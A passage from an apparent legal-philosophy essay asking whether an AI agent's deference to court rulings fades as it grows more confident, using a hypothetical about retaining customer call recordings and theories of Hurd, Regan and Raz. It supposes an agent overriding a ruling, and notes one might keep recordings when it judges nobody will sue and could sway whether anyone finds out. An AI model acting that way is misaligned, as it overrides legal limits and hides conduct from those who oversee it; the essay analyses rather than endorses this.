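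International law still gives judicial decisions roughly the status that Hale gave them. Article 38(1)(d) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists them, alongside the writings of leading scholars, as "subsidiary means for the determination of rules of law". Under Article 59, the court's decisions bind only the parties, and only in that case. If the recordings dispute had arisen between two states under a treaty, a ruling in a case between other states would be a guide to what the treaty required, but a later court could reject it if it found the reasoning unpersuasive.

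### What the legislature meant

A statute's text can differ from what the legislators intended. Suppose the legislature passed the recordings statute when businesses kept letters, and forbade them to keep "customer communications" for more than a month. Those words seem to cover recorded phone calls, though the legislators may have been thinking only of letters. A court that follows the text would rule against keeping recordings for more than a month. Its ruling would be good evidence of what the text requires but poor evidence of what the legislators intended, so the agent needs to know which question the court was answering.

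Judges cannot see into legislators' minds, and the agent can read the same committee reports and debates, so judges may have little advantage over the agent in working out what legislators intended.

A legislature's later silence may add little support to a ruling, even if it has left the court's reading alone for years. *Let Congress Do It* argues for an absolute rule of following past interpretations of statutes, but rejects one argument for it, that silence shows approval, as untrue to how legislatures work. Thomas objects that silence is not a law passed by both houses of Congress and presented to the president. He also quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's point that the issue is what the law meant when Congress enacted it, not what the current Congress wants.

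The legislature's silence may still be weak evidence that the court was right. Suppose the legislature corrects one misreading in ten within a decade and never overturns a correct reading. An agent that starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the court was wrong should still put them at about 17 to 1 after ten years of silence, so its confidence falls only from 95% to 94.5%. Silence would be stronger evidence if legislatures usually corrected courts' mistakes.

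### What courts and officials will do next

In an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised law students to look at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him. He defined the law as predictions of what courts would in fact do. Under this prediction theory, the ruling is excellent evidence of what the law is. Trial judges have to follow the appeals court, so the company would almost certainly lose a suit even if the agent's reading of the statute was better.

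The original payoffs left out enforcement, so we need new ones. Suppose that keeping the recordings is worth +1 unless someone sues and wins, in which case the company ends up with −5. If the company would lose 97% of suits and the chance of a suit is $s$, keeping them is worth

$$1 - 6 \times 0.97\,s = 1 - 5.82\,s.$$

If a suit is certain, keeping them is worth −4.82, whether the agent's confidence in its own reading is 0.83 or 0.999. But keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of a suit is below about 17%. So an agent that defers for this reason still defers when it is confident about the statute, but stops when it is confident that nobody will sue. That is worrying if the agent manages the records, because it may be able to influence whether anyone finds out.

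The agent would also defer less if it foresaw that the Supreme Court was about to reverse the appeals court. The theory has an additional problem for the judges of a final court, who can't decide what the law is by predicting their own decision and so need some other idea of what they are looking for.

### Rulings that make the law

A fifth view holds that a ruling makes the law, so it is not evidence of some separate fact. Leggatt traces this view to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his follower John Austin, who ridiculed the declaratory theory as a fiction. Bentham complained that judges make law the way people train a dog, by waiting until it does something and then beating it. According to Leggatt, the dominant view among writers on legal theory by the twentieth century was that the common law consists of rules made by judges.

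If rulings make law, the court cannot be wrong about what the law now is. The agent may be certain that the statute permitted the recordings until the ruling, but that is no reason to doubt that they are illegal now. If the original payoffs depend on the law as it stands after the ruling, keeping the recordings is worth −5.

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". He meant that nobody could overrule the Court, which is compatible with its being wrong. He had just said that a higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of the Court's own decisions, so his remark is not a statement of the fifth view, although it may sound like one.

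In 1898, Britain's highest court confirmed that it was bound by its own past decisions, a rule it abandoned in 1966. Lord Halsbury accepted that lawyers might think a particular judgment mistaken, but said it would be disastrous to let people reargue every question. An agent that accepted this reason would keep deferring no matter how sure it became that a ruling was wrong, because the value of settling a question doesn't depend on settling it correctly.

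James Madison's position fell between treating rulings as evidence of the law and treating them as lawmaking. He had considered the Bank of the United States unconstitutional but later accepted it. Murphy (2003), in *Separation of Powers and the Horizontal Force of Precedent*, recounts Madison's explanation that a long series of decisions, by legislatures and officials as well as courts, was evidence of a public judgment that superseded individual opinions. Madison thought that precedents could settle the meaning of a law but not alter it, so the public's reading had to be at least plausible. He could have remained sure that his own reading was better and still had no doubt that the public had settled on another. A single appeals court ruling would hardly show that the public had settled the question of customer recordings, but twenty years of consistent rulings might.

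Leggatt thinks judges change the law without legislating, because they have to interpret the law to apply it, and later courts must generally treat certain courts' decisions as correct. He also points out that a ruling, unlike a statute, has no authoritative wording, so people can disagree about how far it extends. Lawyers "distinguish" an earlier case by finding a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Lord Denning once said of a decision he disliked that it concerned a paint shop, and might bind the court if another such paint shop turned up. An agent skilled enough at distinguishing cases could accept every ruling as law and still conclude that none applied to its company.

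An agent that is certain the recordings are illegal can still ask whether it should delete them. On the fifth view, the agent knows what the law is, but someone who shares Hurd's doubts about legal obligation would say that this knowledge alone gives it no reason to obey.

### How courts weigh other people's readings

Courts face a version of the agent's problem when an agency or an earlier court has already interpreted the law in front of them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), the question was whether fireguards who had to stay on or near their employer's premises were working while they waited for a call. The official who administered the relevant labor statute had published views on such questions. The Court said that his views did not control judges' decisions but did offer experience and informed judgment. How much weight they deserved depended on several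 factors:

- how thoroughly the official had considered the matter
- whether his reasoning was valid
- whether he had been consistent over time
- anything else that gave his views "power to persuade".

Under *Skidmore*, judges defer to an agency until they find its reading unpersuasive, which is close to evidence-only deference. They can assess thoroughness and consistency without deciding the question themselves, much as Hurd's citizen can look for good motives and resources. But judging whether the reasoning is valid requires them to consider the merits, and a judge who is already sure the agency is wrong will probably find its reasoning weak.

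From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine often required judges to defer more than this. If a statute was ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if they thought another reading was better. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review federal agencies, requires judges to decide questions of law themselves, so they may no longer defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Justice Elena Kagan called the decision "Hubris Squared" in her dissent, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024).

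*Loper Bright* left two kinds of deference to agencies in place. First, judges can still look to an agency's reading of a statute for guidance, as *Skidmore* allowed, and that reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. This deference ends when the judge is convinced another reading is better. Second, if a statute gives an agency discretion, judges decide how far the discretion extends and then respect the agency's reasoned choices within those limits. A judge who is certain she would have chosen better still has to accept such a choice, because Congress gave the decision to the agency.

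The Supreme Court applied both parts of this approach in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about the scope of environmental reviews. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, it held that an agency's reading of a telemarketing statute did not bind trial courts in private suits, though they should give it appropriate respect.

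Lower courts don't have this freedom with the Supreme Court's precedents. Before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had spent decades limiting *Chevron* and had not relied on it to uphold an agency's reading since 2016. Lower courts still had to apply the doctrine, as the Court acknowledged in *Loper Bright*, because even the Court's "crumbling precedents" bind them. A trial judge must defer to the courts above her until they or the legislature change the rule, even if she is confident that they are wrong.

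The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but it usually needs more reason than believing they were wrong. It also considers how well the earlier decision was reasoned, whether its rule is workable and how much people have relied on it. In his *Gamble* opinion, Thomas proposes instead that the Court should correct a "demonstrably erroneous" precedent, meaning one whose interpretation the text does not permit, regardless of those factors. If the interpretation was permissible, later justices may, but need not, keep the precedent even if they would have read the text differently.

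Thomas draws on a 2001 article by the legal scholar Caleb Nelson, *Stare Decisis and Demonstrably Erroneous Precedents*. Murphy describes Nelson's thesis as a proposal that courts defer to earlier judicial opinions in the way *Chevron* had courts defer to agencies. Under this approach, a justice could be 99% sure that another reading is better and still defer to the precedent, if she thinks a competent lawyer could reach the precedent's reading.

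In *Gamble*, for example, Thomas reconsidered his doubts about a long line of cases that allow the state and federal governments to prosecute someone separately for the same conduct. After studying the history, he concluded that nobody had shown those cases to be wrong, let alone demonstrably wrong, and he voted to keep the rule. He also says that justices needn't check every precedent they cite and can assume that their predecessors did their job until a litigant or a persuasive opinion gives them reason to doubt it.

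Commentators disagree about what the usual factors are for. Aimonetti (2020), in *Second Guessing Double Jeopardy*, argues that some of them would still matter under Thomas's test because they can help a judge decide whether the earlier interpretation was permissible. On this view the factors are evidence about the text, so a judge who was already sure would not need them. Law & Liberty's *Why Justice Thomas Is Wrong about Precedent* defends precedent by arguing that settling a constitutional question has value of its own, which judges must weigh against the original meaning. That value would remain even if a judge was certain that the precedent was mistaken.

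Thomas's test is difficult to apply because a judge must decide which readings are permissible. In *Loper Bright*, a decision Thomas joined, the U.S. Supreme Court said that it makes no sense to call an interpretation permissible if it isn't the best one. If that is also true of precedents, any judge who is sure of the best reading can treat every other reading as an error. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes Nelson's observation that people who consider the law more determinate are more likely to find past decisions demonstrably wrong. An AI system that is very confident in its method of interpretation might therefore find such errors in many precedents, even if it applied the test sincerely.

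Thomas limits his test to the Supreme Court's treatment of its own precedents. He makes no claim about whether lower courts must follow them, and he says that a court's judgment binds the parties to the case. The test is for judges with the power to correct a ruling for everyone. The agent lacks that power, though the company could ask a court to reconsider.

### Which targets allow fading

Suppose the agent becomes virtually certain that the statute permits the recordings. Whether it still has reason to defer to the court depends on what it was using the ruling to find out.

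| What the ruling is evidence of | Is certainty about the statute enough to end deference? | What else could end it |
|---|---|---|
| What morality requires | No | Certainty about what the company owes its customers |
| What the statute already required | Yes | Nothing else is needed |
| What the legislature meant | Only if the agent is also sure that the text matches the legislators' intentions | Certainty about those intentions |
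| What courts and officials will do next | No | Confidence that courts will change course or that nobody will sue |
| What the public has settled | No | Signs that the question is still open, or that the settled reading is implausible |
| Nothing separate, because the ruling makes the law | No | A later ruling or statute, a relevant difference in the facts, or a decision not to obey |

In the first three rows, the ruling doesn't change the facts it is evidence of. The agent can learn about morality, the statute or the legislators' intentions from other sources, and as it learns more, the ruling adds less and the agent can have less reason to defer. If the court were infallible, the agent would lose nothing by following it however much it knew, as with the infallible human in the off-switch game. But Hale, Vaughan and Blackstone all accepted that judgments can be mistaken.

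In the other rows, the ruling helps cause the fact the agent wants to know. Learning more about the legal system would make the agent surer that the trial judge will follow the appeals court, or that the law has changed. A highly capable agent could be 99.9% sure that the court misread the statute and just as sure that the company would lose in court. It would then have almost no reason to use the ruling as evidence of what the statute meant, but it would still have as much reason as before to expect other people to act on the ruling.

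## Does evidential authority imply fading deference to courts?

Hurd and Regan developed the evidential account for human citizens, who rarely know more law than a court does. To see what it implies for a more capable agent, it helps to set out the argument for fading deference in steps:

1. A court's ruling bears on what an agent should do only as evidence.
2. An agent should weigh that evidence together with all its other evidence.
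3. A capable enough agent will sometimes have evidence of its own that outweighs the ruling.
4. So in those cases, the ruling does not give the agent a sufficient reason to comply.

The evidence here concerns what the statute required before the court ruled. If the agent instead consulted the ruling to predict what courts would do next, being good at reading statutes would not end its deference.

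Larry Alexander, who shares the evidential view, argues in a passage Hurd quotes that citizens who knew their institutions were fallible would sometimes disagree with a decision and disobey it. He therefore thought there could be good grounds for demanding compliance, at least where the citizens' mistakes would probably be worse than the institution's.

### What else a ruling changes

The first premise is too strong as it stands. Rulings have effects, and someone who thinks a court's authority is purely evidential can weigh those effects like any other facts. Sanctions are the most obvious example. Raz's theory leaves room for them too. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that a threat of punishment can add a reason to act, separate from the reason a legitimate command creates by itself.

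Other people may also rely on a ruling. Suppose customers have heard that companies must delete their recordings, so they speak more freely on the phone. Keeping the recordings would then harm them even if the statute permits it. If that harm is 0.7 on the scale of the original payoffs, the agent should keep the recordings only if its confidence that the statute permits this is above 0.95, up from 0.83. If the harm is greater than 1, the agent should delete them however confident it is. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that treats the ruling as a reason in itself, but here the reason is the customers' expectations. If the customers have never heard of the ruling, which seems more likely, the agent doesn't have this reason.

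Coordination gives the agent a reason of the same kind. Regan credits Raz with the point that people can't solve a coordination problem until they recognize that they are in one and know that others recognize it too. Governments help people do this and also help them choose a solution. A ruling might do the same for companies that share customer files and need a common date for deleting them. An agent that understood the statute perfectly would still need to know what the other companies expected.

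Quigley (2023) argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that an individual with some estimate of what other people will do can treat the benefits of coordination as ordinary reasons. He also points out that a state's power to coordinate benefits everyone, whereas its advantage in knowledge varies from person to person. An agent's reason to coordinate therefore need not shrink as the agent gets better at reading statutes.

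The first premise should therefore cover only the ruling's authority, and the conclusion only the reason that this authority provides. An agent without sufficient evidential reason to comply might still have good reason to do so because of the ruling's effects. The recordings case has no fines, by stipulation, and we can also assume that nobody is relying on the ruling. In practice such effects will often matter, but they depend on other people knowing about the ruling or finding out what the agent did.

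### Can a ruling replace the agent's other evidence?

Hurd can't easily make evidential deference more stable by giving up the second premise and letting rulings displace the agent's own evidence. She considers whether theoretical authority is defeated by the same dilemma she raised against practical authority. If advice barred people from considering contrary evidence, they would have to believe things solely because someone had advised them, and even a tip that it will snow in Ecuador would justify belief. She replies that advice doesn't bar people from considering other evidence, because they add it to everything else they know. She couldn't give this reply if rulings displaced other evidence.

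Some epistemologists reject the premise, at least about experts. *Preemptive Authority* sets out the dispute. On one view, a layperson weighs an expert's judgment against other evidence, and a very confident layperson may sometimes be right to reject it, especially if the expert has said something obviously false. On the other, the expert's judgment replaces the layperson's own reasons. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version of the second view. They argue that the authority's belief typically gives the layperson reason to think that someone better at evaluating the layperson's evidence has already evaluated it, and that the layperson should then stop relying on that evidence directly.

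If this is right, the second premise is false for most citizens who disagree with a court. But Constantin and Grundmann's reason for displacing the layperson's evidence does not apply to an agent with good grounds for thinking that it evaluates legal evidence better than the court. Such an agent should still weigh the ruling with everything else. Rejecting the premise therefore affects how deference fades more than whether it fades. An agent that weighs rulings gives them less influence as it improves, while an agent that defers for Constantin and Grundmann's reason follows the court completely as long as it is a layperson by comparison, and may stop quite suddenly when it no longer is.

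### How reliable the agent must be

The third premise depends on numbers. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether keeping the recordings is lawful. It reads the statute and concludes that it is, and its readings are right 97% of the time. The court, which is right 90% of the time, says that keeping them is unlawful. If the agent and the court make their mistakes independently, the odds that the agent is right are

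$$\frac{0.97}{0.03} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 3.6 \text{ to } 1.$$

This is a probability of about 78%, so keeping the recordings has an expected value of about −0.31. The agent deletes them even though it thinks the court is probably wrong.

The agent's confidence falls from 97% to 78% when a court contradicts it, because most of its mistakes occur in those cases. In 1,000 questions like this one, the agent and the court are both right in 873 and both wrong in 3. Only the court is wrong in 97, and only the agent is wrong in 27. They therefore disagree in 124 cases, and the agent is right in 97 of those, or 78%.

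If the agent's readings are right 99% of the time, the odds rise to 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. Keeping the recordings is then worth +0.5, so the agent deviates from the ruling. In general, if the agent is right with probability $a$ and the court with probability $c$, the agent should deviate when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} > 5 \times \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The 5 is the possible loss divided by the possible gain. For a court that is right 90% of the time, the agent breaks even at odds of 45 to 1, or a probability of about 97.8%.

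The argument that deference will fade therefore holds only if the agent's reliability improves faster than the courts'. If the odds of being right doubled for both, the agent's confidence in a disputed case would stay at 78%, and disputes would become rarer. Courts might keep pace by using similar AI tools.

The margin is also so narrow that the agent's reliability is hard to establish. An agent that is right 97% of the time has about a one in five chance of making no more than one error in 100 test questions. It could easily be mistaken for an agent that is right 99% of the time, even though the two should respond to the ruling in opposite ways.

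A ruling may come from several judges. Suppose three judges agree that keeping the recordings is unlawful, and each is right 80% of the time. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| Who has ruled | Odds that the ruling contributes | Reliability at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| One court, right 90% of the time | 9 to 1 | 97.8% |
| Three judges, independent errors | 64 to 1 | 99.7% |
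| Three judges who share one source half the time | 6.3 to 1 | 96.9% |
| Three judges whose errors always coincide | 4 to 1 | 95.2% |

In the third row, all three judges rely on the same source half the time, such as one side's brief, and reach independent conclusions otherwise. This removes most of the weight of their agreement. Real judges on a panel hear the same lawyers and discuss the case, so an agent that treated their votes as independent would defer too much. It would make the same kind of mistake if it consulted ten copies of itself and counted their agreement as ten independent opinions.

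The agent's errors may also overlap with the court's, particularly if it learned the law from judicial opinions. Suppose both are wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions instead of 3, and each is as reliable overall as before. The court alone is then wrong on 80 and the agent alone on 10, so the agent is right in 80 of their 90 disagreements, or 89%. That is above the threshold, so an agent that is right 97% of the time now keeps the recordings. With more shared errors, the agent disagrees with the court less often but is more likely to be right when it does.

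None of this requires the agent to be a better lawyer than the judges in general. Quigley uses the term "accidental expertise" for special information that bears on one application of a law. In one of his examples, a government has sensibly divided its territory into districts during a pandemic and restricted travel between them. Someone with no training in public health lives next to a boundary, and a relative who is suffering and can't get proper care lives a few streets away on the other side. The government had to draw the boundary somewhere, but it is hard to believe that the government knew better than this person whether they should cross it in this case.

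Rulings are general too. The agent might know that all of its company's callers had consented in writing to the recordings, while the other company's callers had not. If consent could matter under the statute, the agent has relevant evidence that the court never considered. The third premise is therefore easy to accept for some cases, but it is harder to know which ones.

### Where a court differs from the human at the switch

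A court has no special access to morality or earlier law comparable to a human's knowledge of what she wants, so in this respect deference to courts should fade faster than deference to a human about her own preferences.

The difference is one of degree. Hurd remarks that friends sometimes know our desires better than we do, and that a therapist may be an authority on a patient's unconscious anger. A robot might therefore become a better judge of what a human wants than she is, as Rob did once it had booked enough flights for Alice.

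A human can also give the robot feedback because she has access to her own preferences. After staying at the hotel, Alice can tell Rob whether she liked it. Nobody can check the true meaning of a statute this way. To find out whether the agent is right 97% of the time, its developers would need a list of correct answers, and the obvious list is past court decisions. But an agent scored against those decisions counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the court, so the test could never show that it is more reliable than the court. Developers could use cases in which a higher court later reversed a lower one, but there are few of these, and the higher court may be mistaken too. Without good feedback, a cautious agent will be slow to conclude that it has passed the threshold, while an overconfident agent may conclude this without waiting for feedback.

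The order of events also differs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot commits itself before the human answers, whereas the agent already knows how the court ruled and still controls the files. Suppose instead that the agent has read the statute but the court hasn't ruled yet, and the agent could bind itself to delete the recordings if the court rules that keeping them is unlawful.

| How often the agent's readings are right | Ignores the ruling | Binds itself to the ruling | Hears the ruling, then decides |
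|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The agent that is right 97% of the time does equally well whether or not it binds itself, since it would comply anyway. The one that is right 99% of the time would do worse by binding itself, because it would rather override an unfavorable ruling. The break-even point is 97.8% whether the agent decides before or after hearing the ruling, so hearing it first doesn't by itself make the agent deviate at a lower level of accuracy.

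Deference to a standing ruling can fade because the agent can reconsider whether to defer. In a one-shot game, a robot that has handed over its only decision can't take it back when it becomes more confident. The agent, however, faces the question again whenever new recordings arrive, and by then its developers may have improved it or it may have found another argument. It could therefore follow the ruling this year and stop next year, even though neither the statute nor the court has changed.

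### When the court explains itself

The human at the off switch only approves or refuses, whereas a court publishes reasons that the agent can check. An agent that understands the court's argument well enough may learn little more from the fact that the court accepted it.

In probability theory, one piece of information screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question. Suppose the only connection between the statute's true meaning and the court's conclusion is through the arguments that the judges considered. For an agent that knows all of those arguments and can judge how good they are,

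$$\Pr(\text{lawful} \mid \text{arguments, ruling}) = \Pr(\text{lawful} \mid \text{arguments}).$$

A student who has followed every step of a proof has little reason to care about the mathematician's reputation, though it would matter a great deal to someone who couldn't follow the proof.

This could change what the agent does with the recordings. If its readings are right 97% of the time and it knows only how the court ruled, it deletes them. If it then reads the opinion and finds only arguments it has already considered and rejected, it may conclude that the ruling gives it no new evidence. Its confidence then returns to 97%, and keeping the recordings is worth +0.82. A weak opinion might even count against the ruling, because judges who had a better argument would probably have used it.

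But the ruling was evidence that the agent had made one of its rare mistakes, and an agent that misread the statute may misjudge the opinion for the same reason. Remaining unpersuaded is evidence that the agent is right only if the opinion would often have persuaded it when it was wrong. Suppose the agent never gives up a correct reading because of an opinion. If the opinion would lead it to recognize none of its mistakes, remaining unpersuaded leaves its confidence at 78%. If it would recognize more than about 28% of them, remaining unpersuaded raises its confidence above 5/6, and it keeps the recordings. It would have to recognize about 89% of them to be as confident as it was before the ruling.

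An opinion may also leave out some of what influenced the judges, such as what they observed of the witnesses or a sense of how similar statutes work that is hard to put into words. The agent can't dismiss these influences by refuting the written argument. If the opinion contains a good argument that the agent had missed, the agent will delete the recordings because it now agrees with the court, so it is no longer deferring.

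Published reasons therefore tend to make deference fade faster in an agent that can evaluate them well. How much faster depends partly on whether Hurd or Regan is right about combining advice with the reasons behind it. Hurd thinks people may count both. She considers advice evidence because the adviser is more motivated to find the truth, has more information or is better at drawing inferences. Reading the opinion could give the agent much of the court's information and let it check the court's inferences, but it would not make the agent as impartial as the judges. The ruling would keep some weight, so deference would fade more slowly.

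On Regan's view, as Hurd applies it to advice, an agent can use a ruling that sums up the reasons in place of those reasons, but must not count both. An agent that uses the ruling sets aside its own reading and deletes the recordings, even if its readings are right 99% of the time. An agent that works from the reasons instead gives the ruling no weight and keeps the recordings, even if its readings are right only 97% of the time. Regan's view therefore supports more deference than Hurd's when the agent relies on the court, and less when the agent has examined the arguments itself.

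The ruling can also screen off the agent's own judgment, when the court has considered everything the agent knows and evaluated it better. Usually the court and the agent each have something the other lacks, so the agent should give weight to both the ruling and its own judgment, but the ruling should count for less as the agent learns more of what the court knew.

### Raz's test, applied case by case

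The error-rate threshold from the off-switch game, $N/(P+N)$, leads to the same decisions about the recordings. If the agent's readings are right 97% of the time, its expected gain $P$ from keeping them is 0.97 and its expected loss $N$ is 0.15, so it should follow a court that errs less than about 13% of the time. If its readings are right 99% of the time, the threshold falls to about 5%. The court errs 10% of the time, so the agent complies in the first case and deviates in the second.

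The comparison closely resembles Raz's normal justification thesis, under which authority depends on whether you do better by following someone than by judging for yourself. Authority under Raz's test also varies from person to person. In an example of his that Quigley discusses, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it in other areas. An AI agent that read privacy statutes better than the courts would be in much the same position. Under Raz's theory, courts would have no practical authority in that area over an agent that did better without them.

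A capable agent could therefore stop deferring under either theory, not just the evidential one. But Raz adds what Kirby calls the independence condition, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. It is largely meant to protect people's control over their own lives. It seems to have little bearing on a company's records, so the question there is mostly about reliability.

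The two theories differ over how many decisions to judge at once. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 questions like the one about the recordings, and keeping the recordings is lawful in half of them. The agent's own reading is right on 99% of the 500 clear questions and 90% of the 500 difficult ones. The court is right on 90% of each kind. When the court permits keeping the recordings, the agent still follows its own reading.

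| What the agent does when the court forbids keeping | Clear questions | Difficult questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows its own reading | 235 | 100 | 335 |
| Always complies | 221.5 | 190 | 411.5 |
| Complies only on difficult questions | 235 | 190 | 425 |

The court passes Raz's test over all 1,000 questions taken together, because complying throughout is worth more than never deferring, but it passes only on the difficult ones when each question is judged separately. An agent that can reliably tell clear questions from difficult ones gains 13.5 by deviating on the clear ones, while an agent that mistakes the difficult questions for clear ones loses 90.

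Quigley doubts that Raz can keep his test from becoming the case-by-case version. People can have accidental expertise in any area, so they can't list in advance the areas where they should defer. They would have to consider how confident they are each time, which a pre-emptive directive was meant to spare them. If Quigley is right, a capable agent would behave much the same on Raz's theory as on Hurd's. To avoid that result, Raz would need a way to keep exceptions from multiplying.

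It also matters whether the agent's beliefs about its own reliability are true. Kirby asks whether, on Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate only if the people subject to it reliably believe that it is, and finds support in Raz's writings for both answers. If the belief is necessary, the courts have no authority over an agent that wrongly thinks it is more reliable than they are. If the belief isn't necessary, the courts keep their authority, but the agent won't recognize it.

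The evidential account faces a similar difficulty, because the agent can act only on its own estimate of its reliability. Suppose the agent's readings and the court's are each right 90% of the time, but the agent believes its own are right 99% of the time. When the two disagree, the agent expects to gain 0.5 by keeping the recordings. Each side is actually equally likely to be right, so the agent loses 2 on average by keeping them.

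## Pre-emption and thresholds: can evidential deference be made stable?

An agent that reconsiders every ruling on its merits will comply less often as it grows more confident. Raz thought that a person with good reason to follow an authority should let its directives settle what she does, even when she thinks a directive is mistaken. If a capable agent had reason to do this, it could defer to courts because they are reliable and keep deferring as its confidence grew.

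Raz called his theory the service conception because it justifies an authority by the service it provides to its subjects, "mediating between people and the right reasons which apply to them". Besides the normal justification thesis and the pre-emption thesis, the theory includes a dependence thesis, which requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, accepts most of the theory.

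On Raz's account, an authority may regulate only some acts, and its directives pre-empt only some of a person's other reasons. A ruling on the recordings statute might displace the agent's arguments about what that statute means, but not a separate legal duty to preserve evidence for a trial.

Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, quotes Raz's argument for pre-emption, which is that people would lose the advantage of a more reliable guide if they could challenge a directive every time it was mistaken. This is a risk because people can only challenge the directives that seem mistaken to them, and someone less reliable than the authority will often pick the wrong ones. Taken literally, though, Raz's claim is wrong, because someone who challenged every mistaken directive and no others would always be right.

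Pre-emption displaces reasons without cancelling them. If a friend releases you from a promise, the promise no longer gives you a reason to act. But in Raz's example, the soldier's doubts about taking the van may be as sound after the order as before it. Rocchè uses this difference to explain why an officer might want to both decorate and court-martial a soldier who did the right thing by disobeying an order.

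### When overriding pays

Suppose an authority answers 90% of a large set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a subject who judges for herself answers 80% correctly. If she follows her own view whenever the two disagree, she still answers 80% correctly and gains nothing from having the authority. Raz seems to have had this case in mind.

But she could choose to override the authority only when she feels sure. Suppose she feels sure about 500 of every 10,000 questions, and the authority is right about 90% of those too.

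| What the subject does | Right answers in 10,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges for herself | 8,000 | 80% |
| Always follows the authority | 9,000 | 90% |
| Overrides when sure, and is right 99% of the time when sure | 9,045 | 90.45% |
| Overrides when sure, and is right 85% of the time when sure | 8,975 | 89.75% |

If the subjects' mistakes are independent of the authority's, the subject in the third row disagrees with it on 54 of the 500 questions and is right on about 50 of those, while the subject in the last row disagrees on 110 and is right on fewer than 43. Overriding the authority helps if the subject is right more than 90% of the time when she feels sure, even though the authority is the better judge overall. If a wrong override does five times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the recordings case, she needs to be right about 97.8% of the time when she feels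 sure.

So the authority's greater reliability is not enough to support pre-emption. Raz's argument also requires either that the subject is poorly calibrated, so that her feeling of certainty is a bad guide to when she is right, or that deliberating has some drawback. The third and fourth subjects feel equally sure, so neither can tell from that feeling whether she should override.

The effort of deliberating can outweigh a gain this small. To find the 500 questions, the subject may have to think about all 10,000. Her gain of 45 right answers then averages only 0.0045 per question, and if the effort of thinking about each question outweighs that, she should follow the authority without deliberating. Perry makes the same point about people who are quick to override an authority, since they have to scrutinise its reasoning more often and more carefully.

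Many citizens would find this a good reason not to reopen a court's decision, but it is a much weaker reason for software that can read a statute in seconds. For a capable agent, Raz's argument therefore depends mostly on the agent being poorly calibrated, and it weakens if developers correct that.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes suggests a limited exception to deference. People could reject a clear mistake, such as the missing decimal in his sum of thirty numbers, without redoing the authority's work. But an exception for great mistakes would often require them to redo it.

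Suppose that 100 of the authority's 1,000 mistakes are visible at a glance, and the subject never wrongly thinks she has seen one. Correcting them raises her score from 9,000 to 9,100 with almost no effort. Suppose instead that 100 of the mistakes are very harmful but look like the rest. She would have to work through every question to find them. She would disagree with the authority on about 2,600 questions and be right on only 800 of them, so most of the mistakes she thought she had found would be her own.

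Perry separates two features of a clear mistake. It is easy to notice that something may be wrong, and once you notice, you can be nearly certain that it is. Either can occur without the other. A total might look too high without being obviously wrong. Few people might notice that a court had relied on a repealed definition, but anyone who did would be certain it was a mistake. Perry adds that spotting even a clear mistake takes some familiarity with the underlying reasoning, though not a complete review.

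Whether a mistake is clear also depends on who is looking. A machine that adds thirty numbers instantly can detect any wrong total as easily as a person sees the missing decimal. If a capable agent could make an exception for every mistake that was clear to it, the exception would grow with its abilities and might eventually cover most of the mistakes that courts make. Without the exception, the agent would have to follow rulings that it could easily tell were wrong.

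On Regan's account, a directive loses its force once an agent knows it is mistaken, whether the mistake is clear or great. The distinction matters only because people can recognize clear mistakes with less effort. As an agent gets better at finding mistakes that aren't clear, it has more directives to disregard.

### When the subject becomes the better judge

Raz's account also allows deference to fade. If an agent becomes better than the courts at an entire area of law, they no longer have authority over that agent on grounds of expertise. They might keep some authority on other grounds, such as their ability to coordinate people.

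Raz's account differs from case-by-case deference mainly in when and how quickly deference fades. Suppose a court is right about 90% of the questions in some area. An agent is right about 99% of the questions it feels sure of and 75% of the others, and it feels sure of more questions as it improves. Under case-by-case deference, the agent overrides the court whenever it feels sure. Under Raz's account, it always follows the court until its own average in the area passes 90%, and then follows its own judgment.

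| Share of questions the agent feels sure of | Accuracy of its own judgment | Accuracy if deference fades by case | Accuracy if deference fades by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.2% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 87% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 70% | 91.8% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 97.8% |

The agent's average accuracy passes 90% when it feels sure of 62.5% of the questions. If its mistakes are independent of the court's, an agent whose deference fades by domain then immediately goes from never overriding the court to overriding it on about 18% of questions. An agent whose deference fades by case would have started overriding the court much earlier, and would be doing so on about 7% of questions by that point.

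Fading by case gives better results in every row because the agent keeps following the court on questions it finds difficult. An agent that had outgrown the court's authority could get the same results by still treating rulings as evidence, but it would then weigh each ruling as Hurd recommends.

These results depend on the agent being right 99% of the time when it feels sure. If the true figure is 85% and it feels sure of half the questions, fading by case gives an accuracy of 87.5%, which is worse than always following the court. Fading by domain would prevent this loss as long as the agent believed the court was better on average. But if the agent still believed the 99% figure, it would think it had overtaken the court once it felt sure of 62.5% of the questions, when its true average would be about 81%.

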